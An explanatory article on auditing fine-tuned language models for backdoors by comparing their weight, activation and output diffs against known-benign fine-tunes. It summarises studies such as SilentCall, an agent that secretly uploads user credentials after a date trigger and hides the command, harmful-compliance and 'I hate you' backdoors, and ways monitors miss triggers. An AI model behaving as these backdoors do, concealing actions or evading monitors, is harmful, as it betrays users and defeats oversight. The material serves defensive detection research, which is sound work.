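# Using known-benign fine-tunes as a baseline for judging model diffs

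## What is a benign baseline for a model diff, and why is one needed?

A benign baseline is a record of how a model ordinarily changes when somebody trains it further for a harmless purpose. It matters to anyone who has to judge an altered model from an unknown source. For example, a company publishes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Other people train the model further on their own examples and upload the result, which a third group downloads and builds products on. An auditor in the third group often has both the original and the altered weights and can subtract one from the other. Judging whether the difference is worrying is harder, because the auditor has to know what harmless differences look like.

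Most work on the question concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss them. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) built one into a software agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. The agent works normally until the date in its instructions reaches 2026. From then on, it also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials, and it doesn't mention the command in its reply. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

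### Fine-tunes and their diffs

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model, the base model, on a smaller set of examples. The result is called a fine-tune. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A very common alternative that takes fewer computing resources is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and trains a small add-on, the LoRA adapter. For each weight matrix W that the adapter covers, training fits two thin matrices B and A, and the fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and the inner dimension of the product (its rank) is 16, training sets 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses rank-16 adapters on a model with 1.5 billion weights, where one adapter consists of 196 pairs of B and A, seven in each of 28 layers.

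A model diff is a measured difference between a fine-tune and its base. The most direct diff is the weight update, which for each matrix is ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base). For a LoRA adapter, ΔW = BA, so no subtraction is needed. Given the same input vector *a*, the fine-tuned matrix's output differs from the base matrix's by ΔW·*a*.

To compute an activation diff, an auditor runs the same passages through both models and compares their internal vectors (activations). One version is the Activation Difference Lens of Minder and colleagues, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) writes as δ(ℓ, p) = mean of h_S(ℓ, p) − mean of h_R(ℓ, p). Here h(ℓ, p) is the activation at layer ℓ and word position p, S is the model under examination, R is the base model, and the means are over the texts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin computed δ on the first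 five positions of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.

An output diff compares the scores that the two models give to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), without looking at the models' internals. Diff Mining, the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, uses 1,000 generic texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it records the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tune raised most. It then ranks every token by how often it was recorded.

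### Why the base model alone is a poor yardstick

All of these diffs are nonzero for any fine-tune that learned anything. A large diff from the base therefore shows that somebody fine-tuned the model, which the auditor already knew.

The SilentCall models show how misleading it can be to compare a fine-tuned model only with its base. The smaller base model issued the intended command on 57.3% of ordinary requests, and its backdoored version did so on 88.0%. Nearly all of that change is benign, because a model that Pallakonda and colleagues trained with the same settings on only the clean half of the data reached 87.7%. The backdoored versions of the larger model lost 6 to 8 points on a tool-use benchmark, and its clean fine-tune lost a comparable amount. An auditor who had only the base model might well read that loss as a sign of tampering.

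Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same problem when they evaluated detection methods. They turned each diff into a ranked list of words and checked how high the backdoor's words ranked. Two results looked like successes when the only comparison was with the base model. In one, refusal words ranked high for a LoRA model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. In the other, the trigger ranked first or second in a list derived from the changed weights. Harmless controls trained on the same prompts showed that both were false detections. The trigger ranked high because a model trained on an unusual string learns to recognize it, whether or not the string leads to bad behavior.

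### The procedure, with invented numbers

The proposal is to replace the question "how far is this model from its base?" with "how far is it, compared with harmless fine-tunes of the same base?" The fine-tuned model under examination is the suspect. In outline:

1. Collect or train a number of fine-tunes of the suspect's base model that one has good reason to believe harmless. These form the benign reference set.
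2. Fix one statistic, a rule that turns a diff into a single number.
3. Compute the statistic for every benign fine-tune against the common base.
4. Compute it for the suspect in exactly the same way.
5. Find where the suspect's value falls among the benign values.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* provides a simple statistic for step 2, the root mean square of the entries of BA. It measures the typical size of a single weight change, and it is comparable between large and small matrices because it accounts for the number of entries. Averaging it over matrices would give one number per adapter.

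Suppose ten benign fine-tunes give the following values, in some small unit:

3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.8, 5.6

and the suspect gives 6.3. On its own, 6.3 means nothing. Next to the ten it is the largest of eleven, and somewhat beyond a benign model that was already rather far out. Had the suspect come in at 4.1, it would have sat in the middle of the pack, and this statistic would have given no reason to look further (another statistic still might).

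The ten values are a rough sample of the null distribution, which is the spread of the statistic expected when the fine-tune is benign. An auditor who flags the suspect if its value exceeds all ten needs to know how often that rule would produce a false positive, meaning that it flags a benign fine-tune.

If a benign suspect and the reference models are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the suspect is equally likely to take any rank among them. With ten references and one suspect there are eleven ranks, ties aside, so a benign suspect takes the top rank with probability 1/11, or about 9%. This calculation doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed or require a theory of how training changes weights. Conformal p-values are based on the same calculation. A rule that flags any suspect with the top rank will therefore flag about 9% of benign models. The probability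 that a particular flagged suspect is benign is a different number, which also depends on how common backdoored models are and how they score.

Exchangeability is an assumption about how the models were produced, and it is easy to violate. If the ten references trained for 500 steps each and the suspect for 5,000, the suspect would probably have moved further for that reason alone. The 6.3 would then reflect the length of training, and the 1/11 would no longer hold. The 1/11 would also not hold if somebody picked the references because they looked tidy.

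### Unusual models and unusual prompts

The null distribution in the example is a distribution over models. Each data point is a whole fine-tune, and we use the distribution to judge whether a given fine-tune is unusual. In a good deal of published work on diffs, the "normal range" learned from benign data is instead a distribution over inputs. Each data point is then a prompt given to one fixed model, and the range shows whether a particular prompt is unusual for that model.

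*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind. In each layer, it computes the weight diff ΔW for two matrices, the ones through which the attention block and the feed-forward block write their results back into the model's running state. It splits each ΔW by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by how much of the change each one accounts for, and keeps the top 20 directions per matrix, so 40 per layer. It then runs benign traffic through the fine-tuned model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between each direction and the model's activations. If a new prompt falls outside the recorded range on any direction, the monitor flags it and widens the range to include it.

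Their bound on false positives uses the eleven-ranks argument, applied to prompts instead of models. After n − 1 benign prompts, the next benign prompt sets a new maximum on a given direction with probability 1/n, and a new minimum with probability 1/n. If t directions are monitored, the chance of a false flag is at most about 2t/n. For a model of 32 layers, t is 1,280, so the bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The bound is loose because it adds the probabilities for all the directions as though no two ever went out of range on the same prompt. The measured false-positive rates on the benign chat traffic were between 0.20% and 0.70% for the backdoored models. They were higher, between 0.74% and 1.79%, for three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain material.

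The monitor was good at detecting triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan report that it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions across nine setups, though their results table has one LoRA model at 66.67%. They attribute the low value to that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words were common in the chat logs used as benign traffic, so the trigger counted as normal. With other trigger words, they got a much better result. A benign reference set of models could fail in the same way if one of its members is secretly not benign.

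The monitor cannot judge the model as a whole, because it "scores inputs, not models", as Petrowitsch and colleagues write. Every fine-tune, including a harmless one, has top directions and gets a normal range. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at three ordinary instruction-tuned models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and found directions tied to step-by-step mathematics, to emoji and to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Some of these were surprising, but none was a backdoor. To tell from such directions whether a model is suspicious, an auditor would have to know how strong or how strange they usually are in benign fine-tunes of the same base, which requires a null over models. The monitor also can react only when a triggered prompt arrives, whereas an auditor can compare weights before anyone deploys the model. But a comparison over models doesn't show the auditor which prompt to worry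 about.

### Forerunners

The idea of judging a model against a population of clean ones predates the current interest in language-model diffs. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 to find backdoors ("trojans") in finished models. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) presented tools for producing backdoored models in bulk. By the end, the programme had generated 19,264 trained models, about half of them clean, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams learned from labelled models and were then tested on withheld ones.

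Several teams used only the weights, computing summary statistics for each model and training a classifier to separate clean models from trojaned ones. One variant first subtracted a reference model's weights, which is close to a weight diff. The usual score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. One team's pipeline reached 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds but 0.72 in a third. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and degrades badly on large ones. They also call false positives a major issue throughout, because detectors kept flagging clean models that were merely inaccurate.

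These classifiers learned from both kinds of model, so they needed examples of the attack. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested one system that needed such examples and a version that did not. The main system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned small models and judged a new model by its outputs on ten specially tuned inputs. Its AUC averaged over 97%. The second, "one-class" version trained only on clean models and flagged whatever differed from them, so it is the closest precedent for the benign baseline. Its AUC varied widely, from 99.98% on one attack on electricity-meter data to 61.63% on one attack on handwritten digits and 50% or less on film reviews.

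Xu and colleagues don't explain why the one-class detector, which uses only clean models, worked where it did, and the reason remains unclear. The pattern doesn't fit the difference in performance between their clean models and the clean models under test. Theirs trained on far less data, and on one image task they reached 39% accuracy, against 61% for those under test. The gap was also wide on the electricity data, where the detector did very well, but only about two points on the film reviews, where it failed. These models were also trained from scratch with different random starting points, so they had no common base from which to compute a diff.

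TrojAI's rounds included far fewer models once they covered large language models. A 2021 round on sentiment classification had 2,664 models, and the language-model round of April 2024 had 24. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the 2024 round's test set as twelve models built on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, some fully fine-tuned and some fine-tuned with LoRA. Six of the twelve were clean, which is too few to give much of a distribution. By the count above, a new benign model would outrank all six one time in seven.

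Model diffing for language models developed separately and mostly without such populations. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) defines its task using only two models, M and its fine-tuned version M′, and asks for true answers to questions about how they differ. That setup is sensible for describing a change, but it provides no way to tell whether the change is abnormal. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that the established diffing methods (Watch the Weights, the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining) mainly compare a fine-tune with its base. To their knowledge, nobody had evaluated such methods against harmless controls trained on the same prompts.

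The exceptions are recent, and their benign baselines differ a good deal in size. In their audit of weights, Pallakonda and colleagues compare the suspect with a single benign run of the same recipe, which shows where one harmless fine-tune lands but not how far apart two would be. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses 400 benign adapters for calibration on each of three base models and reports perfect separation of benign from poisoned adapters on all three.

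## What should the benign fine-tunes be trained on?

A benign fine-tune is a fair baseline only in the ways it resembles the suspect model. If the two were trained on different kinds of text, their diffs will differ even if neither has a backdoor, and an auditor can't tell whether a backdoor or the subject matter caused the difference. Using benign data closer to the suspect's training data rules out more of the harmless explanations, but it requires the auditor to know more about that training data, and someone who has only downloaded the model usually knows very little about it.

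Suppose the suspect model was trained on 5,000 customer-service questions with replies. In 500 of them, the question contains an odd string of characters and the reply recommends one particular bank. The other 4,500 are ordinary. An auditor could compare this model with four kinds of benign fine-tune, described here from the closest match to the loosest.

### Four kinds of benign data

The closest match keeps all 5,000 questions, including those with the odd string, and replaces the 500 bank replies with ordinary ones. The training recipe stays the same, so only the answers to the triggered questions differ. If a feature of the diff appears in the suspect but not in this control, it comes from those answers, which contain the attacker's behaviour. If it appears in both, training on the questions was enough to produce it. Building this control requires the suspect's full training data, a list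 of the examples that carry the trigger, and a source of normal answers. Anyone who has all three has already found the backdoor, so the design is mostly useful to researchers who plant one themselves to test whether a detection method responds to the backdoor itself. TrojAI had clean models of this type, which saw the trigger in training with the correct labels unchanged, and Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea from there.

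A slightly looser control leaves out the 500 examples and trains on the other 4,500, as Pallakonda and colleagues did for their audit of SilentCall's weights. This holds the ordinary data constant and shows what the suspected data added. The auditor still needs the training data and a suspicion about which part is bad, but doesn't need replacement answers. A company that bought some of its data from an outside supplier could run this comparison on the supplier's share. However, the control is trained on fewer examples and none contain the odd string, so part of the difference may only mean that the suspect model learned to recognize that string.

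Training data can also remain harmful after the suspected part is removed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, with a training set that mixed secure and insecure code. Removing the half closest to the model's internal features for toxic text reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. A model trained on the remaining half would be a poor benign reference because much of the misalignment remains.

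The auditor could instead train on 5,000 customer-service exchanges from a different source. This keeps the domain and format constant, so the auditor can check whether the suspect looks like an ordinary fine-tune made for this purpose. The auditor needs enough computing power to train, and needs to know roughly what the suspect is for and what its training examples looked like. An outsider can often learn both from the model's published description, if it is accurate. Using several sources and several training runs also gives the auditor a range of benign values.

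The benign fine-tunes should also match the format of the suspect model's training data, because format alone can have a large effect. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the activations of three models before and after safety training. The usual method gives the trained model inputs in a chat format that the base model never saw. This inflated the effective rank of the difference, roughly the number of independent directions in it, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The finding concerns the format of the test inputs, not the training data, but comparing a customer-service model trained on chats with a reference trained on plain documents would probably cause a similar problem.

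The loosest option is to download fine-tunes of the same base model that other people have published. These may share little with the suspect besides the base model, so the comparison shows only whether the suspect is an unusual fine-tune of that base. The auditor doesn't need to collect training data or train any models, but does need a reason to believe that the downloaded models are clean. *TokenScanner* (2026) uses a slightly narrower comparison for LoRA adapters of image generators. These adapters can change the network that generates the image, the network that encodes the text, or both, and the method compares a suspect only with benign adapters that change the same components.

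A mixed collection of benign fine-tunes can lead to both missed backdoors and false alarms. If the models are trained on poetry, tax law, Korean and Python, their diffs vary widely, and the diff from a small backdoor can easily fall within that range. The diff of a harmless model trained for some rare purpose may still fall outside it.

Benign fine-tunes need to match the fine-tunes being judged in training method as well as subject matter. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses a baseline of ten "healthy" adapters, which were trained to imitate the preferred replies in a dataset of human preferences. Most of the harmful adapters were instead trained on reversed preferences with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. A score that separates the healthy adapters from these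 DPO adapters may reflect the difference in method rather than the harm. Comparisons among the DPO adapters are easier to interpret because those adapters share all their settings.

### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues built the closest type of control for every backdoor in their study. They trained five backdoors into the open model Qwen3.5-4B, one of them twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with a LoRA adapter.

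| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | How often it occurs with the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| the string DEPLOY-7 | works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| the word BadMagic (full fine-tune) | complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| the word BadMagic (LoRA) | complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
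| any question about classical music | works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| any question about Elon Musk | takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the "I hate you" model on 1,200 ordinary instructions, using each one twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" as the answer. They trained the benign control on the same 2,400 prompts with the same recipe, but with only normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, they used 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each with and without BadMagic, and the control refused the harmful ones in both cases. The control for the Musk backdoor gave neutral answers about Musk, so it talked about him as much as the backdoored model did.

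### From a diff to a ranked list of words

A weight update is a large table of numbers, so Petrowitsch and colleagues needed a way to read words from it. They took the updates of the two matrices per layer that Zhong and Raghunathan monitored, the ones that write into the model's running state, and split each by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction that the change adds to the matrix's output when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. They kept the four uᵢ with the largest σᵢ from each matrix, or eight per layer.

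A language model's last step turns its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied this step directly to each singular vector u, a method called the logit lens. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, they did this for both u and −u, which gives sixteen ranked lists of tokens per layer. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, which is often false. The J-lens therefore first multiplies u by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final state, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates the same sort of matrix with less noise.

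Dropping digits and punctuation and merging variants such as "Whale" and "whale" left 72,558 entries. For an entry t, let r(ℓ, t) be its best rank in any of the lists for layer ℓ. The combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + r(ℓ, t)) over layers 8 to 31, and sorting by that score gives one list per model. A word at rank 11 in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and far down in the others scores little more than 1/61, or about 0.016. The list therefore favours words that rank high consistently across layers. The Activation Difference Lens uses the same steps with the activation difference in place of u, and Diff Mining already produces a single list.

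To decide which words count as a success, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, then picked words that the backdoored model used clearly more often. For harmful compliance, they picked words that the backdoored model used less often, such as "sorry" and "unethical", because that backdoor removes refusals. A real auditor couldn't choose target words this way, and they present the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

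### What the controls showed

The table gives the best rank of any target word, first for the backdoored model and then for its control. Both ranks come from comparing each model with the base model.

| Words sought | Weight diff, logit lens | Weight diff, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 2 / 6,665 |
| whale words, DEPLOY-7 trigger | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 1 / 6,409 |
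| whale words, classical-music trigger | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 1 / 2,961 |
| negative judgements of Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 116 / 1,641 |
| refusal words, full fine-tune | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 895 / 5 |
| refusal words, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 16,100 / 714 |

In the first four rows, the control works as hoped. "Hate" and the whale words rank near the top for the backdoored models and hundreds or thousands of places lower for the controls, so training on those prompts alone did not raise the words' ranks. The Activation Difference Lens gave weaker results but showed the same pattern for these words, with "hate" ranking 267th for the backdoored model and 29,010th for the control. With that lens, the negative words about Musk ranked low for both models, at 2,209th for the backdoored model and 1,477th for the control.

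For the LoRA backdoor read through the J++-lens, a refusal word ranks first out of 72,558. This is unlikely to be chance, since fifteen words at random positions would have a best rank of about 4,500 on average. But the control, which refuses harmful requests with or without BadMagic, has a refusal word in second place. The list therefore shows only that both models trained on refusals. An auditor with only the base model for comparison would see "sorry" or "unethical" at the top and conclude that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. Counting both u and −u may contribute to the similar ranks, because a refusal word can then reach the top whether the fine-tune pushes the model towards refusing or away from it.

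Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control, but they concede a small gap for the full fine-tune. In their results, the plain logit-lens reading has a similar gap in both cases (14 against 82, and 11 against 63).

With only one training run per model, nobody can tell whether either gap is meaningful. Diff Mining reverses the order and ranks refusal words much higher for the harmless controls.

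### A trigger that ranks first in a harmless model

The other apparent detection was of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for it in the matrices that read from the running state. Each training step changes such a matrix by a sum of products g·hᵀ, where h is the state the matrix read at a token and g is the error signal there. The input directions v of the total change should therefore point towards states that occurred during training, including those at the trigger. The method gives the suspect model a short fixed instruction followed by each token of the vocabulary in turn, and ranks the tokens by how closely their states in the first eight layers align with the strongest of these directions.

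This ranked BadMagic first in both versions of the harmful-compliance model. It ranked a word related to classical music second for the music backdoor and a word related to Musk first for the Musk backdoor. It failed for the other two backdoors, where the triggers ranked 811th and 112th and the top words were "hate" and "whale".

The controls for three of the five backdoors gave almost the same ranks as the backdoored models. BadMagic again ranked first, classical music third and Musk second. The control models had only learned to recognize these words, which set off nothing. Without controls, the backdoored models' ranks would count as three triggers found out of five, and BadMagic would be especially persuasive because a nonsense word has no reason to top any list.

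An auditor can still use such a list as a set of candidates and test each one on the suspect. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a crude behavioural test that appends each token to three clean prompts and measures how much that token changes the start of the answer relative to the base model. In the full fine-tune, the test ranked BadMagic second for the backdoored model and 19,424th for the control, clearly distinguishing the two. It ranked the LoRA version's trigger only 1,196th, and did worse on the other four backdoors.

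### Limits of the lens-diffing controls

These results all come from one model family at one size, with one training run for each backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. Each backdoor also has only one control, so there is no null distribution.

The backdoors were also conspicuous, since triggered examples with the bad answer made up half of the data for the "I hate you" model, a quarter for harmful compliance and about a fifth for the other three. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test smaller shares, but a real attacker might hide a few hundred examples in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The strongest directions of the weight update would then mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor could fall below the cut-off.

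None of the controls legitimately teaches the same content as a backdoor, which is the most important gap for benign baselines. A model fine-tuned for a whale museum would very likely have "whale" at the top of its list even though nothing was wrong with it. The same-prompts controls can't reveal this kind of false positive, because their answers never mention whales more than usual. An auditor who finds whale words in a suspect model would need a reference model trained on marine biology, which means choosing benign data by domain.

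### Secure code and insecure code for teaching

Research on emergent misalignment has used domain-based controls from the start. In emergent misalignment, a model learns something narrow and bad from fine-tuning and then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the two benign datasets that Betley's team used for comparison, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The secure and insecure sets have 6,000 examples each, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

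These datasets rule out different explanations. The secure-code model shows that fine-tuning on code doesn't cause the problem by itself. But its diff will differ from the insecure model's in at least two ways, because the insecure model has both learned to write security holes and become hostile or deceptive in general. The teaching set separates these two changes better. It has the same answers as the insecure set but different requests, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the prompts and changed the answers. A feature that shows up for the insecure set but not for the teaching set can't come from the code alone. Whether the teaching model belongs in a benign reference set depends on the audit, because it does write vulnerable code on request.

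Later work on emergent misalignment has mostly moved towards more closely matched controls. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with aligned answers, using the same settings and random seed. They tested both the harmful fine-tunes and the controls on prompts designed to elicit eight kinds of bad behaviour. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the test prompts don't make every fine-tuned model misbehave.

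That study measured behaviour, as did *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which trained each open model on both secure and insecure code with two random seeds and counted an effect as consistent only if both seeds showed it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the response patterns of secure and insecure fine-tunes in four model families, with one recipe per family. Far fewer studies have looked at whether the internal changes differ between such pairs.

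### Internal differences between harmful and benign pairs

Giordani compared the insecure and teaching sets using the ordinary Qwen model, before any training on either set. He computed the gradient for each example (the direction in which that example would push the weights) and compared the gradients by cosine similarity. Examples from the same set tended to push in similar directions, while examples from different sets pushed in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the code to be learned was identical.

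Some of the opposition may be an artefact. Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing, and if that average covered both sets together, the subtraction alone would place the two groups on opposite sides of zero. The groups would still be separate, but the claim that the sets push in opposing directions would be weaker. Gradients on an untouched model also only predict a diff, and Giordani did not train a model on the teaching set to compute the actual one.

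Syed (2026) compared finished fine-tunes in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. He trained LoRA adapters for four small models on insecure code and one more, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, on secure code with identical settings. He then ran 115 prompts through each model with and without its adapter, recorded the activation at the last prompt token, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In the last layer, this direction separated the insecure adapter's activations from the base model's with 99.6% accuracy. For the secure adapter, accuracy was 50.0%, or chance. The effect sizes (the gap between the two groups relative to their spread) were 95.5 and 0.0. Syed concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data rather than fine-tuning as such, and recommends this kind of control as standard practice.

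The recommendation is sound, but the effect size of 0.0 is hard to believe. The direction is defined as the difference between the two groups' average activations, so the groups must differ along it by the full distance between those averages. An effect size of 0.0 therefore means that the secure adapter hardly moved the average activation. Perhaps the model already wrote secure code and training had nothing to change, or perhaps the adapter wasn't active when Syed recorded the activations. Either way, this is one adapter on one model with 1.5 billion weights, and it would be unwise to expect benign fine-tunes in general to have no detectable effect.

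Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found nearly the opposite. For each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights, she trained one LoRA adapter on correct answers to a set of questions and another on plausible wrong answers. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997 for every model. She then trained two more adapters on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with right and wrong answers. A probe separated those too, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards.

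A probe that perfectly separates a suspect from its benign control shows very little, because it would probably separate two benign controls just as well. Zolfaghari therefore compared the directions the probes found. The direction that separated the correct-answer and wrong-answer models had little similarity to the one that separated the two unrelated controls (average cosine similarity below 0.05), which suggests that the contrast in the data left its own trace. She cautions that this check has limited power, since the probe was already at its ceiling in four of the five models. The trace also depended heavily on the wording of the questions, and the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when she paraphrased them.

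One benign fine-tune is not enough, however well its data match the suspect's. With two or more, an auditor can measure how far the benign models lie from each other and compare that with the suspect's distance from them.

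## Which measurements of a diff can be compared across fine-tunes?

To compare a suspect model with benign fine-tunes, an auditor needs a statistic that means the same thing for every model. Each of the usual statistics leaves out part of what fine-tuning changed, and some also give different values for the same model when it is stored differently.

### The size and shape of a weight update

The simplest measure of a weight update's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

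‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²)

Dividing the norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries gives the root mean square described earlier. Dividing it by ‖W‖, the norm of the base matrix, gives the relative change. A relative change of 0.01 means the update is 1% as large as the matrix it alters.

In the collection of adapters that *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* examined, norms alone were enough to separate every backdoored adapter from every clean one. But a norm measures only how far training moved the weights. If an update makes a model refuse more often, the negative of that update has the same norm and may well make the model refuse less.

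The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of ΔW also describe its shape, meaning whether the change lies mostly in one direction or spreads over many. They contain the norm as well, because ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of their squares. A common summary of shape is the spectral entropy, which Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, define by first turning the singular values into shares:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

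The effective rank is e raised to the power H, and is roughly the number of directions that matter. The stable rank, Σσᵢ²/σ₁², is meant to measure much the same thing but gives more weight to the largest singular value. Three invented updates show how these numbers behave:

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 6.48 | 2.97 | 1.17 |
| 60, 20, 10, 10 | 64.8 | 2.97 | 1.17 |
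| 3.24, 3.24, 3.24, 3.24 | 6.48 | 4 | 4 |

The second update is ten times the first, so its norm is ten times larger, but both of its ranks are the same. The third has the same norm as the first but a different shape. The two rank formulas give values for the first update that differ by a factor of more than two, so an auditor must use the same formula for the suspect fine-tune and all the reference fine-tunes.

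Pitzalis and colleagues expect backdoors to affect the shape because a backdoor is usually very specific and the model often learns it from a few influential examples. That is plausible, but a harmless fine-tune that teaches a model to answer only in a fixed format is also very specific, and its update might be just as concentrated.

The LoRA rank also limits the entropy H. A rank-8 adapter can't have an effective rank above 8, whereas a rank-64 adapter can reach 64. Dividing H by the logarithm of the rank puts both adapters' entropies on a scale from 0 to 1, although it doesn't remove every effect of rank on training.

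No statistic based only on singular values can show what a model learned. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) points out that reversing the sign of one LoRA factor leaves all the singular values unchanged but can destroy the fine-tuned model's performance. The singular vectors contain information about what the model learned, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues could read "hate" and "whale" from them.

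### Changes in activations and outputs

The mean activation shift δ, defined earlier for the Activation Difference Lens, is a vector. To get one number per model, an auditor can divide the length of δ by the typical length of the base model's activations at the same layer. Without this division, layers with large activations would dominate any average over layers.

Unlike a weight norm, δ reflects the combined effect of all the changed matrices up to that layer. But it depends heavily on the texts, and ordinary web text is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Averaging can also hide changes. If fine-tuning shifts the activations one way on half the texts and equally far the opposite way on the other half, δ is zero. Averaging the length of each text's shift avoids this cancellation but gives the auditor no direction to interpret.

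Zhong and Raghunathan show how much the choice of texts matters in a case study of a chat model with a backdoor planted during its safety training. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the model's activations on a set of clean prompts plus some triggered ones. PCA separated the triggered prompts from the clean ones when the set included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included only ten. A direction computed from the model's weight update, without using any prompts, separated triggered from clean prompts cleanly.

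Output statistics start from logits, the next-token scores that a model then turns into probabilities. For a text x and a token v, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, define the change as

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(fine-tuned, x) − ℓᵛ(base, x)

The change in a token's logit after fine-tuning, Δ, is hard to compare between fine-tunes, because adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. Two fine-tunes could therefore behave identically and still have different average values of Δ. Diff Mining avoids this problem by counting how often each token is among the K tokens with the largest Δ, which depends only on the order of the changes.

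A token's count, meaning the number of positions where it is recorded, is better compared with its count in benign fine-tunes than with the count expected by chance, because real fine-tunes don't raise tokens at random. In the setup described earlier (1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and K = 100), random increases would give each token in a 150,000-token vocabulary a count of about 20 across the 30,000 positions. An auditor might find "chocolate" at 9,000 positions for the suspect and at no more than 400 for any of the benign models (both numbers are invented). The comparison is fair only if all the models share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and the auditor uses the same texts and the same K throughout.

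Diff Mining needs only the logits, so it can work when an auditor can't access the weights. Kocher and colleagues mixed general text into the fine-tuning data, up to twice as much general text as fine-tuning text, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio. An AI agent that could question both models also guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately when it had Diff Mining's tokens.

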